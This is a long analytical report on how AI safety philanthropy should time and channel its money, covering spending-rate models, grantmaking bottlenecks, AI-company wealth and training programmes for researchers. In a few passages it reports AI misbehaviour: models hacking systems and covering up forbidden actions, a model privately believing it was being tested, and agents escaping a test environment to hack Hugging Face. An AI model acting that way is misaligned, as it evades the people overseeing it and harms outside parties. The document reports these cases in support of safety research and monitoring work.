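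The argument is less encouraging for a funder who learns today that AGI is four years away, because the chance to spend earlier has passed. Spending $34 billion instead of $4 billion would still almost double the research, which could easily be worth the money with human lives at stake. But the same money would have paid for much more research if it had been spent earlier. Jones's budgets for short deadlines don't account for how much less research money buys when it is spent in a rush.

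The $34 billion estimate depends heavily on η, which is a guess. Cook and Corlouer's 90 per cent range for η is 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.6, matching the ten-year programme in four years would cost about $7 billion. At 0.1, it would cost about $15 trillion, or half of American GDP. Funders would learn more about the value of a crash programme from a better estimate of η than from most refinements to the rest of the model.

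Starting early may also be best for AI companies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra computing power for safety research from its customers, it should take relatively more early, since what it learns reduces the danger later. Under the model's main assumptions, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is lower.

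### What money is worth after AGI

Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, built a simpler model. Donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, investing the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the donors have paid for enough research. Otherwise, everyone survives and the donors can spend what is left on other good things.

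Dickens also finds that a nearer date calls for faster spending, but his rates are much lower. With a median date a century away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 per cent of their capital a year. With a median around 2050, spending should peak at 3 per cent a year. Even with a median only ten years away, donors should spend only 5 per cent a year in the first decade, then 1 to 2 per cent if AGI still hasn't arrived.

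Dickens's rates seem to be lower mainly because his model gives value to money left over once AGI arrives, so donors hold a lot back. In Cook and Corlouer's model, that money is worthless, so the funder has no reason to keep any. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, leftover money also had no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it.

Which assumption is better depends on the donor. If AGI makes the world enormously rich, another billion dollars may not do much good afterward, so someone who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe should be willing to spend nearly everything before then. A donor who would otherwise fund malaria nets has a better reason to save, though those nets are also worth buying before AGI arrives. Under either assumption, Dickens's model is a poor guide to very short timelines because it allows only one decision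 per decade, which makes AGI in two years equivalent to AGI in nine.

### Which arrival date to prepare for

Funders who are unsure when AGI will arrive also have to decide which possible date to prepare for. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives two reasons to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. First, if AGI arrives soon, it will probably resemble current systems, so researchers have a better idea of what will help. Second, an extra project now makes more difference if AGI arrives soon, because only today's researchers can help. If it arrives late, many people will have decades to work on safety, and each project adds less as the total grows.

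Cotton-Barratt combined these reasons with the probabilities:

value of early work / value of later work = (Pe / Pl) × (Ne / Nl) × (Wl / We)

P is the probability that AGI arrives early (e) or late (l), N is how relevant today's work will be, and W is the total amount of work that people will do before AGI arrives. At the time, "early" meant within twenty years and "late" meant in the fifty years after that. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22 for the ratio of P(e) to P(l), 1.5 for N(e) to N(l), and 10 for W(l) to W(e). Multiplied together, these make an extra project aimed at early arrival worth about 3.3 times as much as one aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely.

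A second calculation gave the opposite result. If work done now attracts people to the field, and they attract others, then work aimed at late arrival has more time to multiply. Under that assumption, the median estimates made it worth about 1.5 times as much as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results. The estimates varied so widely that the first formula gives a ratio of 0.12 with all the lowest answers and about 150 with all the highest.

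The first formula is still useful if "early" means a much shorter period, such as the next three years. If the chance that AGI arrives in that period is 15 per cent, the middle of Erdil's range, the ratio of probabilities is about 0.18, close to the 2015 figure. If today's work is again 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, an extra project should prepare for arrival within three years as long as a later arrival would allow at least four times as much work in total. That seems likely, since the field's funding has just tripled in a year. So even someone who expects AGI to arrive fairly late has a good reason to fund work that prepares for early arrival.

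The argument can fail if the problem is much too hard to solve in the time available. Cotton-Barratt assumes that people have very little idea how hard it is, so each doubling of the work adds about the same chance of success. But on Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, early work on a very hard problem may achieve almost nothing. For example, if the chance of success is 0.1 per cent now and each large programme of research multiplies the odds by ten, the first programme raises the chance to about 1 per cent, the second to 9 per cent and the third to 50 per cent. If there is time for only one programme before an early AGI, that programme adds less than a percentage point. A funder might do better to save for the possibility that AGI arrives later and there is time for all three.

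Cook and Corlouer found that saving can be best even if the median date for AGI is 2030. In their example, the chance of success starts at 0.1 per cent, other catastrophes are unlikely to make the work pointless, and research can largely replace influence. In another example, the median date is 2050 but the funder should spend quickly now, because influence fades or soon becomes expensive and research is a poor substitute for it. Saving was only occasionally best when timelines were short. But someone who thinks nothing useful can happen in the next three years can't dismiss saving just because AGI is near.

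### How far to trust the numbers

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs, and most are guesses. Cook chose them and admits to having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". In a later test, Cook gave nearly every input a range of values and looked for spending schedules that did well across those ranges. The best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent of capital a year. If the rate could change in 2030, it was best to spend about 8 per cent a year before then and 6 per cent afterwards. These figures come from a small number of simulations, and the typical forecast for AGI in 2022 was about 2040, but they are still a good reason not to treat 35 per cent as a target.

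Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the timing of philanthropy, found mistakes in the model large enough to make its numerical results unreliable. One concerns the "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can rush to spend some of the remaining money. Cook and Corlouer wanted this rushed spending to be less productive, so they lowered η from 0.3 to 0.05 for research. But whether a lower η reduces output depends on the units of money. If money is counted in millions, spending $200 million a year produces 4.9 units of research at the normal η and 1.3 at the lower one. If it is counted in billions, the same spending produces 0.62 units at the normal η and 0.92 at the lower one, so rushed spending looks more productive. Cook replied that the main results don't include a fire alarm, which is true of the table above. But the model still isn't a reliable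 way to decide how much money donors should hold back for the last months before AGI.

Trammell also doubts that one can treat all donors as a single funder. If one donor spends more, another may respond by spending less, and Trammell reached different conclusions by modelling this as a game. Cook thought the simplification was reasonable because the donors share a goal. The simplification has since become less accurate, because Coefficient provided about 70 per cent of the philanthropic money in 2025 but will provide only about 55 per cent in 2026, with several other large funders making their own decisions.

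Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research the modelled funder doesn't pay for. This omission is harder to justify now than in 2022, because most safety papers at the main conferences now come from outside the field's established organisations. Outside research could make donors' money less valuable by solving problems without them, or more valuable by advancing a hard problem to the point where further work brings faster progress. The model can't be used to tell which is happening. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will make safety research much cheaper, which would be a reason to save, and the delay between giving money and getting work done, which is a reason to start spending early.

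Savings are also riskier than in the main model, which assumes smooth growth, because much of the new money is in shares of AI companies. One contributor to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) cites an estimated 10 per cent chance that the leading companies lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects the chance is higher. Another suggests this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. That is right if the crash happens because AI has stalled. The shares then act as insurance, making donors rich when AGI is near and they most need the money. But a financial crisis or a lawsuit could wipe out the companies' value without delaying AGI by much. A donor who wants to fund safety work in the next few years would be wise to sell some of the shares now.

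A funder with a mistaken timeline would spend at the wrong rate, and Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates how much this matters. For a problem of medium difficulty, Cook compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. If AGI is near, a funder who had planned for the later date could raise the chance of success by 35 to 40 per cent by switching to the right schedule. If AGI is further off, a funder who had planned for the earlier date could raise it by about 20 per cent. On these assumptions, planning for too late a date is the worse mistake. For a hard problem, however, the greatest loss comes from being wrongly confident that AGI is near, because the funder has already spent the money.

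Moving from a 40 to a 60 per cent chance that the early forecast is right makes very little difference to the best rate of spending. A donor therefore doesn't need to settle the argument between Erdil and Kokotajlo before deciding to spend much faster than funders did in 2022.

### What kind of work to fund

The arrival date should also change what donors pay for. In 2014, many experts expected human-level AI in about 2040 or 2050. That year, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a short essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compared research on a specific problem with work that helps people do more or better research later. Specific research done decades in advance might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done near the time, because the researcher could easily choose the wrong problem or lack tools that later researchers will have. Recruiting people,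 improving their skills or working out which problems are most important might be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits have time to build up.

A short timeline reverses much of this advice. If effort put into growing the field compounds at 20 per cent a year, one unit becomes about 95 over 25 years but only about 2 over four. Specific research also becomes less risky, since people can study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. Ord's original plan set aside the decade after 2014 for building up the field and the following decades for more specific research, so it would be time for a shift even if AGI were still expected in 2040.

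Ord made an exception for research that has to happen in stages, where each result depends on the one before. Adding people can't speed up such work much, so it has to start early. If the timeline is short, there may not be time to finish a long sequence of stages. Suppose a team can either build a monitor in 18 months or develop a complete theory of how models work in eight years. The theory would reduce the risk five times as much, but only if it is ready before AGI. If the monitor has a 90 per cent chance of being finished before AGI arrives, the theory is the better choice only if its own chance is above 18 per cent. Erdil's median of 2040 would favour the theory, while near certainty that AGI will arrive by 2030 would favour the monitor.

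Anthropic's interpretability team recently faced a similar choice. It used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Meanwhile, models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to supervise them by reading what they write. Some have also hacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time.

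Lindsey justifies the change by these present needs, not by a forecast of AGI. But a short timeline would justify the same change, and the needs result from how capable the models have become. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that need solving for AGI to go well, and to measure its progress by experiment.

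One of Anthropic's newer tools shows what the quicker kind of work can achieve. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret by reading it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe this state in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When they used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's internal state reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

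The training does not require the descriptions to be accurate in every detail, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey thinks such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence, although Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them. A complete theory might have given much stronger guarantees, but a monitor that catches some bad behaviour is more useful if the theory would arrive too late.

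Anthropic's team will continue some basic research on how models think and how their training generalises. But two leading teams are now concentrating on quicker results, so fewer people are working towards a full understanding of neural networks. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about diminishing returns implies that this makes the slower research more valuable to any donor who thinks there is a good chance that AGI is still ten or fifteen years away.

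## How fast donors' money can be turned into projects

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money becomes research as soon as the funder spends it. In practice, a grantmaker, who chooses projects on a donor's behalf, has to find a project, investigate it and get it approved. The recipients then have to hire staff, and the staff have to produce something. If AGI is three years away, a one-year delay uses up a third of the time left.

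### From a donor's account to a finished experiment

Donors can find projects most easily when researchers have already proposed them. Coefficient Giving sometimes publishes a request for proposals, which lists subjects it wants to fund and invites researchers to apply. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), one such request helped its technical safety team increase its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

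Finding projects to fund is much slower when nobody is doing the work yet. A grantmaker then has to identify the gap, sketch an organisation to fill it and persuade somebody to start one. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, writes in the letter that this takes far more labour per dollar at first. It can be worthwhile, because the new organisation may later absorb much larger sums. In May 2026 Coefficient still counted dozens of projects that needed a founder, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors. It had closed a request for proposals to free staff for this kind of grantmaking.

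Grantmakers spend working hours investigating a project. Once they finish a recommendation, most of the approval time is spent waiting for someone senior to read it.

Hiring can take longer than either. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. So even an established group with committed funding expected to need about a year to double its research staff.

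Suppose a grantmaker needs four months to investigate and approve a grant, and the recipient then needs twelve months to hire. Cutting the grantmaker's part to two weeks shortens the total wait from 16 months to 12 and a half, which is useful but removes only about a fifth of the delay. Coefficient Giving also thinks hiring is a major source of delay, and that money an organisation receives today is worth more than money it receives in two years.

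A team that already exists can produce results sooner. Coefficient awarded Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The grant helped keep an independent team available when OpenAI needed one, though it didn't create the investigators' expertise in those eight months.

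### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient claimed in May 2026, while advertising for staff, that the main obstacle to turning donors' money into projects was a shortage of people to choose the grants. Dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers could find and check projects for them. Coefficient expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. For each person it failed to hire, that money would usually stay in an account for another year.

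The lower figure, $30 million a year, is believable. Coefficient's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, so the new employee would make roughly 17 grants a year, or one every three weeks. But the figure overstates how much research the employee would add, because colleagues would have made some of those grants anyway.

One commenter found the claim hard to reconcile with what they knew of the field. They could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. The commenter had sometimes served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recruits investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. The commenter argued that Coefficient could use this method too if it works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund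 should stop using it if it doesn't.

Coefficient's reply gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and other funders' money is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It would do some good with the money, but less than Coefficient requires of its grants.
- It has only recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
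- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion, and nobody is free to do it.

Out-of-date investigations and a long queue are signs of too few grantmakers. Hiring more people at Coefficient wouldn't give a grantee the other funders it wants, and when an organisation falls below Coefficient's bar, the shortage is of good enough projects. Coefficient didn't estimate how often each reason applied, so its reply doesn't show how much of the unspent money was waiting for staff. But the commenter's examples don't refute the claim either, because five grants of $10 million each would use only a twentieth of what Coefficient expected to give in 2026.

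The two sides were also partly talking about different work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, and someone who knows the field can probably spot the good applications in a month. Coefficient wanted many of its new staff to plan strategy and recruit founders, which takes longer and needs more knowledge of the field.

Hiring grantmakers is also difficult. Coefficient said that recent graduates had done well in general grantmaking jobs, but it can hire only as many as its experienced managers can supervise. It extended the May deadline because too few people had applied. Some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and Berger doesn't plan to match that.

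### Fewer signatures and larger grants

By September 2026 Coefficient Giving had made its grant process much quicker. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Investigations are shorter, and staff have cut steps that added delay, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders, and thinks many people now at frontier AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects.

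These changes seem to have worked better than Coefficient expected. In March, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff would be busy creating organisations that could grow later. Six months later, its commitments were on course to nearly triple. Staff time was still the main limit, but it evidently restricted giving less than Berger had thought.

Very large grants save a funder the most staff time. The $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation, equals about 90 average grants from 2025. But Irving, rather than Coefficient, now has to turn the money into projects. At $600,000 a year for each person's pay and overheads, it would employ about 90 people for three years. The largest group in the 2025 headcount of technical safety workers had 50 people. Resolution can spend some of the money on computing power sooner, but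 much of it won't fund research until Irving has hired one of the largest teams in the field.

Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A long investigation would have added little to what everyone knows about Tsimerman's ability. It is less clear whether alignment contains problems that great mathematicians can make progress on, since nobody has a good formal statement of AI risk as a whole. Two more months of interviews probably wouldn't have settled that, but the institute's work might. Because this is an initial grant, Coefficient also has a natural point at which to stop funding.

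### Whether quality keeps up

Coefficient hasn't published evidence that its faster grants are as good as its slower ones. It treats the amount it gives as a rough sign of how many exciting projects it is finding, but a lower standard would raise that amount too. It says it still turns down many proposals, including good ones. Most of the 2026 grants are too recent to judge by their results.

One encouraging case is Coefficient's 2019 grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a good argument for small grants to unproven people. It is weaker evidence for very large grants, and Berger chose the example after a decade in which other small grants presumably failed.

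A quicker process can be worthwhile even if it leads to more mistakes. Suppose a full investigation takes four times as long as a quick one and raises the share of good grants from 60 to 75 per cent. A grantmaker could then make four quick grants in the time it takes to make one careful one. On average, the quick approach would produce 2.4 good grants and the careful approach 0.75. If money is plentiful and staff time is scarce, the quick approach is better.

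That assumes a bad grant only wastes money. If a bad grant does twice as much harm as a good one does good, the totals become

four quick grants: 2.4 − (2 × 1.6) = −0.8

one careful grant: 0.75 − (2 × 0.25) = 0.25

A commenter on the May advertisement cited an early grant from Coefficient to OpenAI, which they said looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, as a possible example of such harm. A failed monitoring tool can hardly do as much damage, so Coefficient should be quick to approve monitoring tools and slow to approve anything that might speed up AI development or discredit the field.

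It could also test the new process without much extra work. Staff could fully investigate a random tenth of the quick approvals afterwards and count how many they would have refused.

### The $370 billion estimate

Far more money may be on the way. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates the amount from OpenAI and Anthropic at $370 billion. In May the OpenAI Foundation owned 26 per cent of OpenAI, which was worth $850 billion, so its stake was worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which would be about $90 billion if they owned 13 per cent of a company worth $900 billion, as Ransohoff assumed. Employees' donations, which Anthropic matches, added perhaps $60 billion.

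These fortunes consist of shares, which are hard to spend until the companies sell stock to the public. Anthropic has now done so. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier offering, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking in private fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

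The newer prices give a larger total than Ransohoff's. The table values Anthropic's shares at $83 and assumes that OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion and that the OpenAI Foundation still owns 26 per cent of it.

| Source of money | May 2026 ($ billion) | November 2026 ($ billion) | What might delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 325 | OpenAI isn't yet public |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 112 | Can't freely sell for up to a year, and may change their minds |
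| Anthropic's employees, with matching | 60 | 66 | Most can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None | 70 | No timetable for giving |
| Total | 370 | 573 | |

Anthropic created the Public Benefit Fund in October with 5 per cent of its shares. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when.

Ransohoff assumed that donors would pay out 10 per cent of their assets a year, or $37 billion of the original $370 billion. American foundations typically pay out 5 to 9 per cent. Donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later, pay out 20 to 25 per cent. If the companies doubled in value and donors paid out 15 per cent, the total would be around $100 billion a year.

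The OpenAI Foundation, the largest of these donors, is giving far less than 10 per cent. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and $1 billion is under half a per cent of the $220 billion Ransohoff attributes to it. If it continued at that rate while everyone else gave 10 per cent, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $37 billion. ICTworks gets a similar figure, about $17 billion, by applying the 5 per cent minimum that American law sets for many private foundations, but points out that neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's founders have to meet it. Donor-advised funds have no minimum either, and although their average payout is high, any one donor can leave an account untouched for years.

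In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), the philanthropic adviser Geneva Global doubts that this surge in giving will live up to expectations, because people have predicted transformative surges before, including after the launch of the Giving Pledge. The historian Benjamin Soskis has also seen few technology executives give away most of their fortunes. But he told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that people who got rich from AI may act more urgently, because they expect the technology to bring either great peril or great benefits.

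### How much would reach AI safety

AI safety will compete with many other causes for this money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the new fund might support traditional charities, give money directly to particular groups or help workers whom AI displaces. Anthropic will keep its safety research inside the company, where it also has commercial value. The fund can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations, which rules out some AI policy work. The OpenAI Foundation supports life sciences, communities and work on the economic effects of AI alongside its AI resilience programme.

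Donors can also spend money more easily on other causes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that the United States cut its foreign aid by roughly $40 billion a year in 2025. Donors could spend Ransohoff's entire annual sum on replacing the lost aid. Many health programmes already have staff, suppliers and measured results, so a donor who wants to give quickly may find it much easier to buy vaccines than to start an alignment laboratory.

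Ransohoff worries that there aren't nearly enough effective organisations to absorb $50 billion a year, which would fund 50 organisations the size of Coefficient Giving at about $1 billion each. A critic replied that the United States has 1.5 million charities, most of them very small, and that $50 billion would give 200,000 of them $250,000 each. This is a fair objection for food banks and community groups, but almost none of the country's charities could do AI safety research.

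However, even 5 per cent of the $37 billion would strain the field. That is $1.85 billion, enough to double what philanthropists are expected to give to AI safety in 2026. If each grantmaker handled $30 million, distributing it would take about 60 more grantmakers. Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 across all its causes and support departments. Berger said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

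The money may also come late. Anthropic's employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, but most can't sell or donate the bulk of their holdings until spring 2027. The founders may have to keep most of theirs until November 2027. If a new team then needs a year to hire, the founders' money won't produce much research before late 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, the founders' money would come too late to build new teams by then, though it could still buy computing power for existing ones.

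Coefficient can partly solve this by spending its own money sooner and expecting the new donors to take over later. Berger says it wants to speed up for this reason. If the new donors give less than expected, Coefficient's grantees could be left short of funding.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Coefficient provides more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and one of its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to an undisclosed non-profit last year to avoid profiting personally. However, a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

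The conflict of interest is larger for the Public Benefit Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and held shares worth about $74 billion on 23 November. A law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost the fund more than $7 billion, about four times what philanthropists are expected to give to AI safety in 2026. This could affect research even if everyone at the fund acted in good faith, because people who favour a pause in AI development might not apply for its money, or might soften their conclusions if they did.

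The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes concern that the OpenAI Foundation remains tightly bound to OpenAI. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, leads the foundation's AI resilience team. By contrast, when non-profit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to separate foundations with their own governance, such as the California Endowment.

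Outside money can make scrutiny more independent, as it did when Redwood investigated OpenAI. Berger argues that philanthropy should pay for such work because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also rejects the idea that Coefficient is an "Anthropic Foundation". Still, OpenAI could question an investigation funded by Anthropic shareholders, and Anthropic could question one funded by the OpenAI Foundation. A common fund whose donors had no say over individual grants would be easier to trust.

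Personal ties also matter in such a small field. Berger discloses in his letter that his wife joined the staff of MATS, one of Coefficient's grantees, in December 2025. Disclosure is the right response, but requiring fewer approvals leaves fewer people to notice an undisclosed conflict.

Grantees can avoid depending on one donor by finding several. FAR.AI says its mix of funders protects its independence and will help it survive changes in funding. But its supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies. The fortune behind Schmidt Sciences came largely from Google, which owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic. A fall in technology shares could hurt all three funders at once.

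Such falls can be large. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. The company's fund and the employees' matched donations were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share and $144 billion at the $87.64 close, a difference of more than six times the year's philanthropic funding for AI safety. The Next Web warns that a crash could cut the budget for checking AI systems just when the need for it grew, as would happen if an AI accident caused the crash.

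A funder can also become unable to pay what it has promised. Suppose it pledges $100 million a year for three years and holds $300 million in AI shares. If the shares lose 80 per cent of their value after the first payment, the remaining $200 million becomes $40 million, less than half of the second payment. By then the grantees may have hired people because of the pledge. The funder could avoid this by selling enough shares at the start to cover all three years, but Anthropic's founders can't do that until the restrictions on their sales end. Epoch AI's latest grant from Coefficient, $68 million over three years, gives Epoch time to find other support after a crash, as long as Coefficient keeps the money for the later payments in something safer than AI shares.

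## How fast the number of qualified people can grow

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising AI safety projects than people to work on them. More money can't fix this shortage quickly, because training takes time. ARENA, a five-week London programme that teaches the machine-learning skills used in safety research, opened applications for its latest round on 24 February 2026, and participants finished on 26 June. According to ARENA (2026), more than half of the participants were still applying for jobs or waiting for employers to decide at that point.

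Newcomers also need experienced people to supervise them. Extra staff can't speed up research that has to happen in stages. Four six-month experiments run in sequence take two years whether ten people work on them or a hundred.

### Growth rates and deadlines

A field that grows at a yearly rate g becomes ten times as large in

ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years

The number of technical safety researchers doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26 per cent a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take ten years. The whole field, including policy and advocacy, grew from 400 to 1,100, or 40 per cent a year, which would make it ten times as large in about seven years. The second rate is probably too high, since the later count may have included more of the existing policy groups.

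| Yearly growth | Years to grow tenfold | Size after three years | Size after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 2 times | 3.2 times |
| 40% | 7 | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
| 58% | 5 | 4 times | 10 times |
| 115% | 3 | 10 times | 46 times |

If the field needs to be ten times larger and AGI is less than five years away, neither recent growth rate is fast enough. However, nobody has shown that the field needs to be that large.

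Growth may have sped up since 2025. In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people were working full time to make AI go well, roughly double or triple the 2025 count. Some of that difference must come from Erwan's broader description of the work.

### Who supervises the newcomers

In late 2025 MATS Research, part of a large training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had the money to hire but too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who could work almost independently from the start. This left promising beginners with nowhere to gain experience. A few of the larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

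A simple model shows how supervision limits growth. Suppose each experienced researcher trains m newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs τ years before they can train others. If nobody leaves, the yearly growth rate is

(1 + m)^(1/τ) − 1

If every qualified person trains one newcomer at a time and training takes three years, the field grows by 26 per cent a year. With three trainees each, it grows by 59 per cent a year, enough for a tenfold increase in five years. If training takes five years, the field grows by only 32 per cent a year with three trainees each. Shortening the training can therefore matter as much as finding more supervisors.

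Supervisors may be less scarce than the interviews imply. For the winter 2024–25 round of MATS, 87 prospective mentors applied and together asked for 223 fellows, more than the programme could support. For winter 2026 it accepted 27 per cent of the mentors who applied. But guiding a fellow for three months, with help from programme staff, is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. Some of the rejected mentors may also have been poor supervisors.

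Research managers could ease the shortage by taking over planning and coaching from senior researchers. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Even so, she found that research managers were particularly hard to hire.

### What training programmes deliver

MATS pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. For its summer 2026 round, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 100 mentors. BlueDot teaches many more people at an earlier stage, and BlueDot Impact's *About us* says that over 10,000 have taken its free online courses. AI Safety Camp is older and much cheaper to run. Their published results measure different things:

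| Programme | Who took part | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Fellows in its first four rounds | 78% of those who answered a survey worked on alignment |
| ARENA | 26 people, from 571 applicants | 6 had safety jobs to go to, all agreed before the course began |
| BlueDot | 342 students in 2022 | 123 worked on AI safety two years later, up from 18 |
| AI Safety Camp | Participants in past camps | 5–10% became safety researchers because of it |

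The MATS figure is less certain than it looks because only 46 per cent of alumni answered the survey (utilistrutil, 2024, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*). The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others did, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine programmes instead of relying on survey replies, and found that about 80 per cent still worked in AI safety. Clay made these judgements quickly and without a formal definition, but they suggest that most MATS alumni stay in the field.

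Staying in the field is weaker evidence that the training made a difference. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for their surveys, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. In MATS's own survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

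BlueDot estimated that the number of its 2022 students working on AI safety rose by 105, but that only about 20 of them would have done something else without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 new workers, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whom the course probably brought in. The 20 were about 6 per cent of the class, close to the result for AI Safety Camp. An outside assessment of the camp, summarised by Longterm Wiki, put its cost at $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher it produced.

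MATS spends more on each person. According to Longterm Wiki, each fellow gets a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, so a fellow costs at least $27,000 before staff, offices and housing. If four-fifths of fellows stay in the field, that is about $34,000 for each one who stays. The cost per researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field is higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

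These programmes can also be valuable for people who would have joined anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS says its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. If AGI is four years away, someone who starts in one year rather than two has three years to contribute instead of two. MATS alumni have also started new organisations. Hobbhahn, whose short-timeline plan depends on monitoring and control, says Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS.

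When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with giving them professional connections. Some of this benefit, such as a stronger CV, may only help alumni get jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, which would add nothing to the field.

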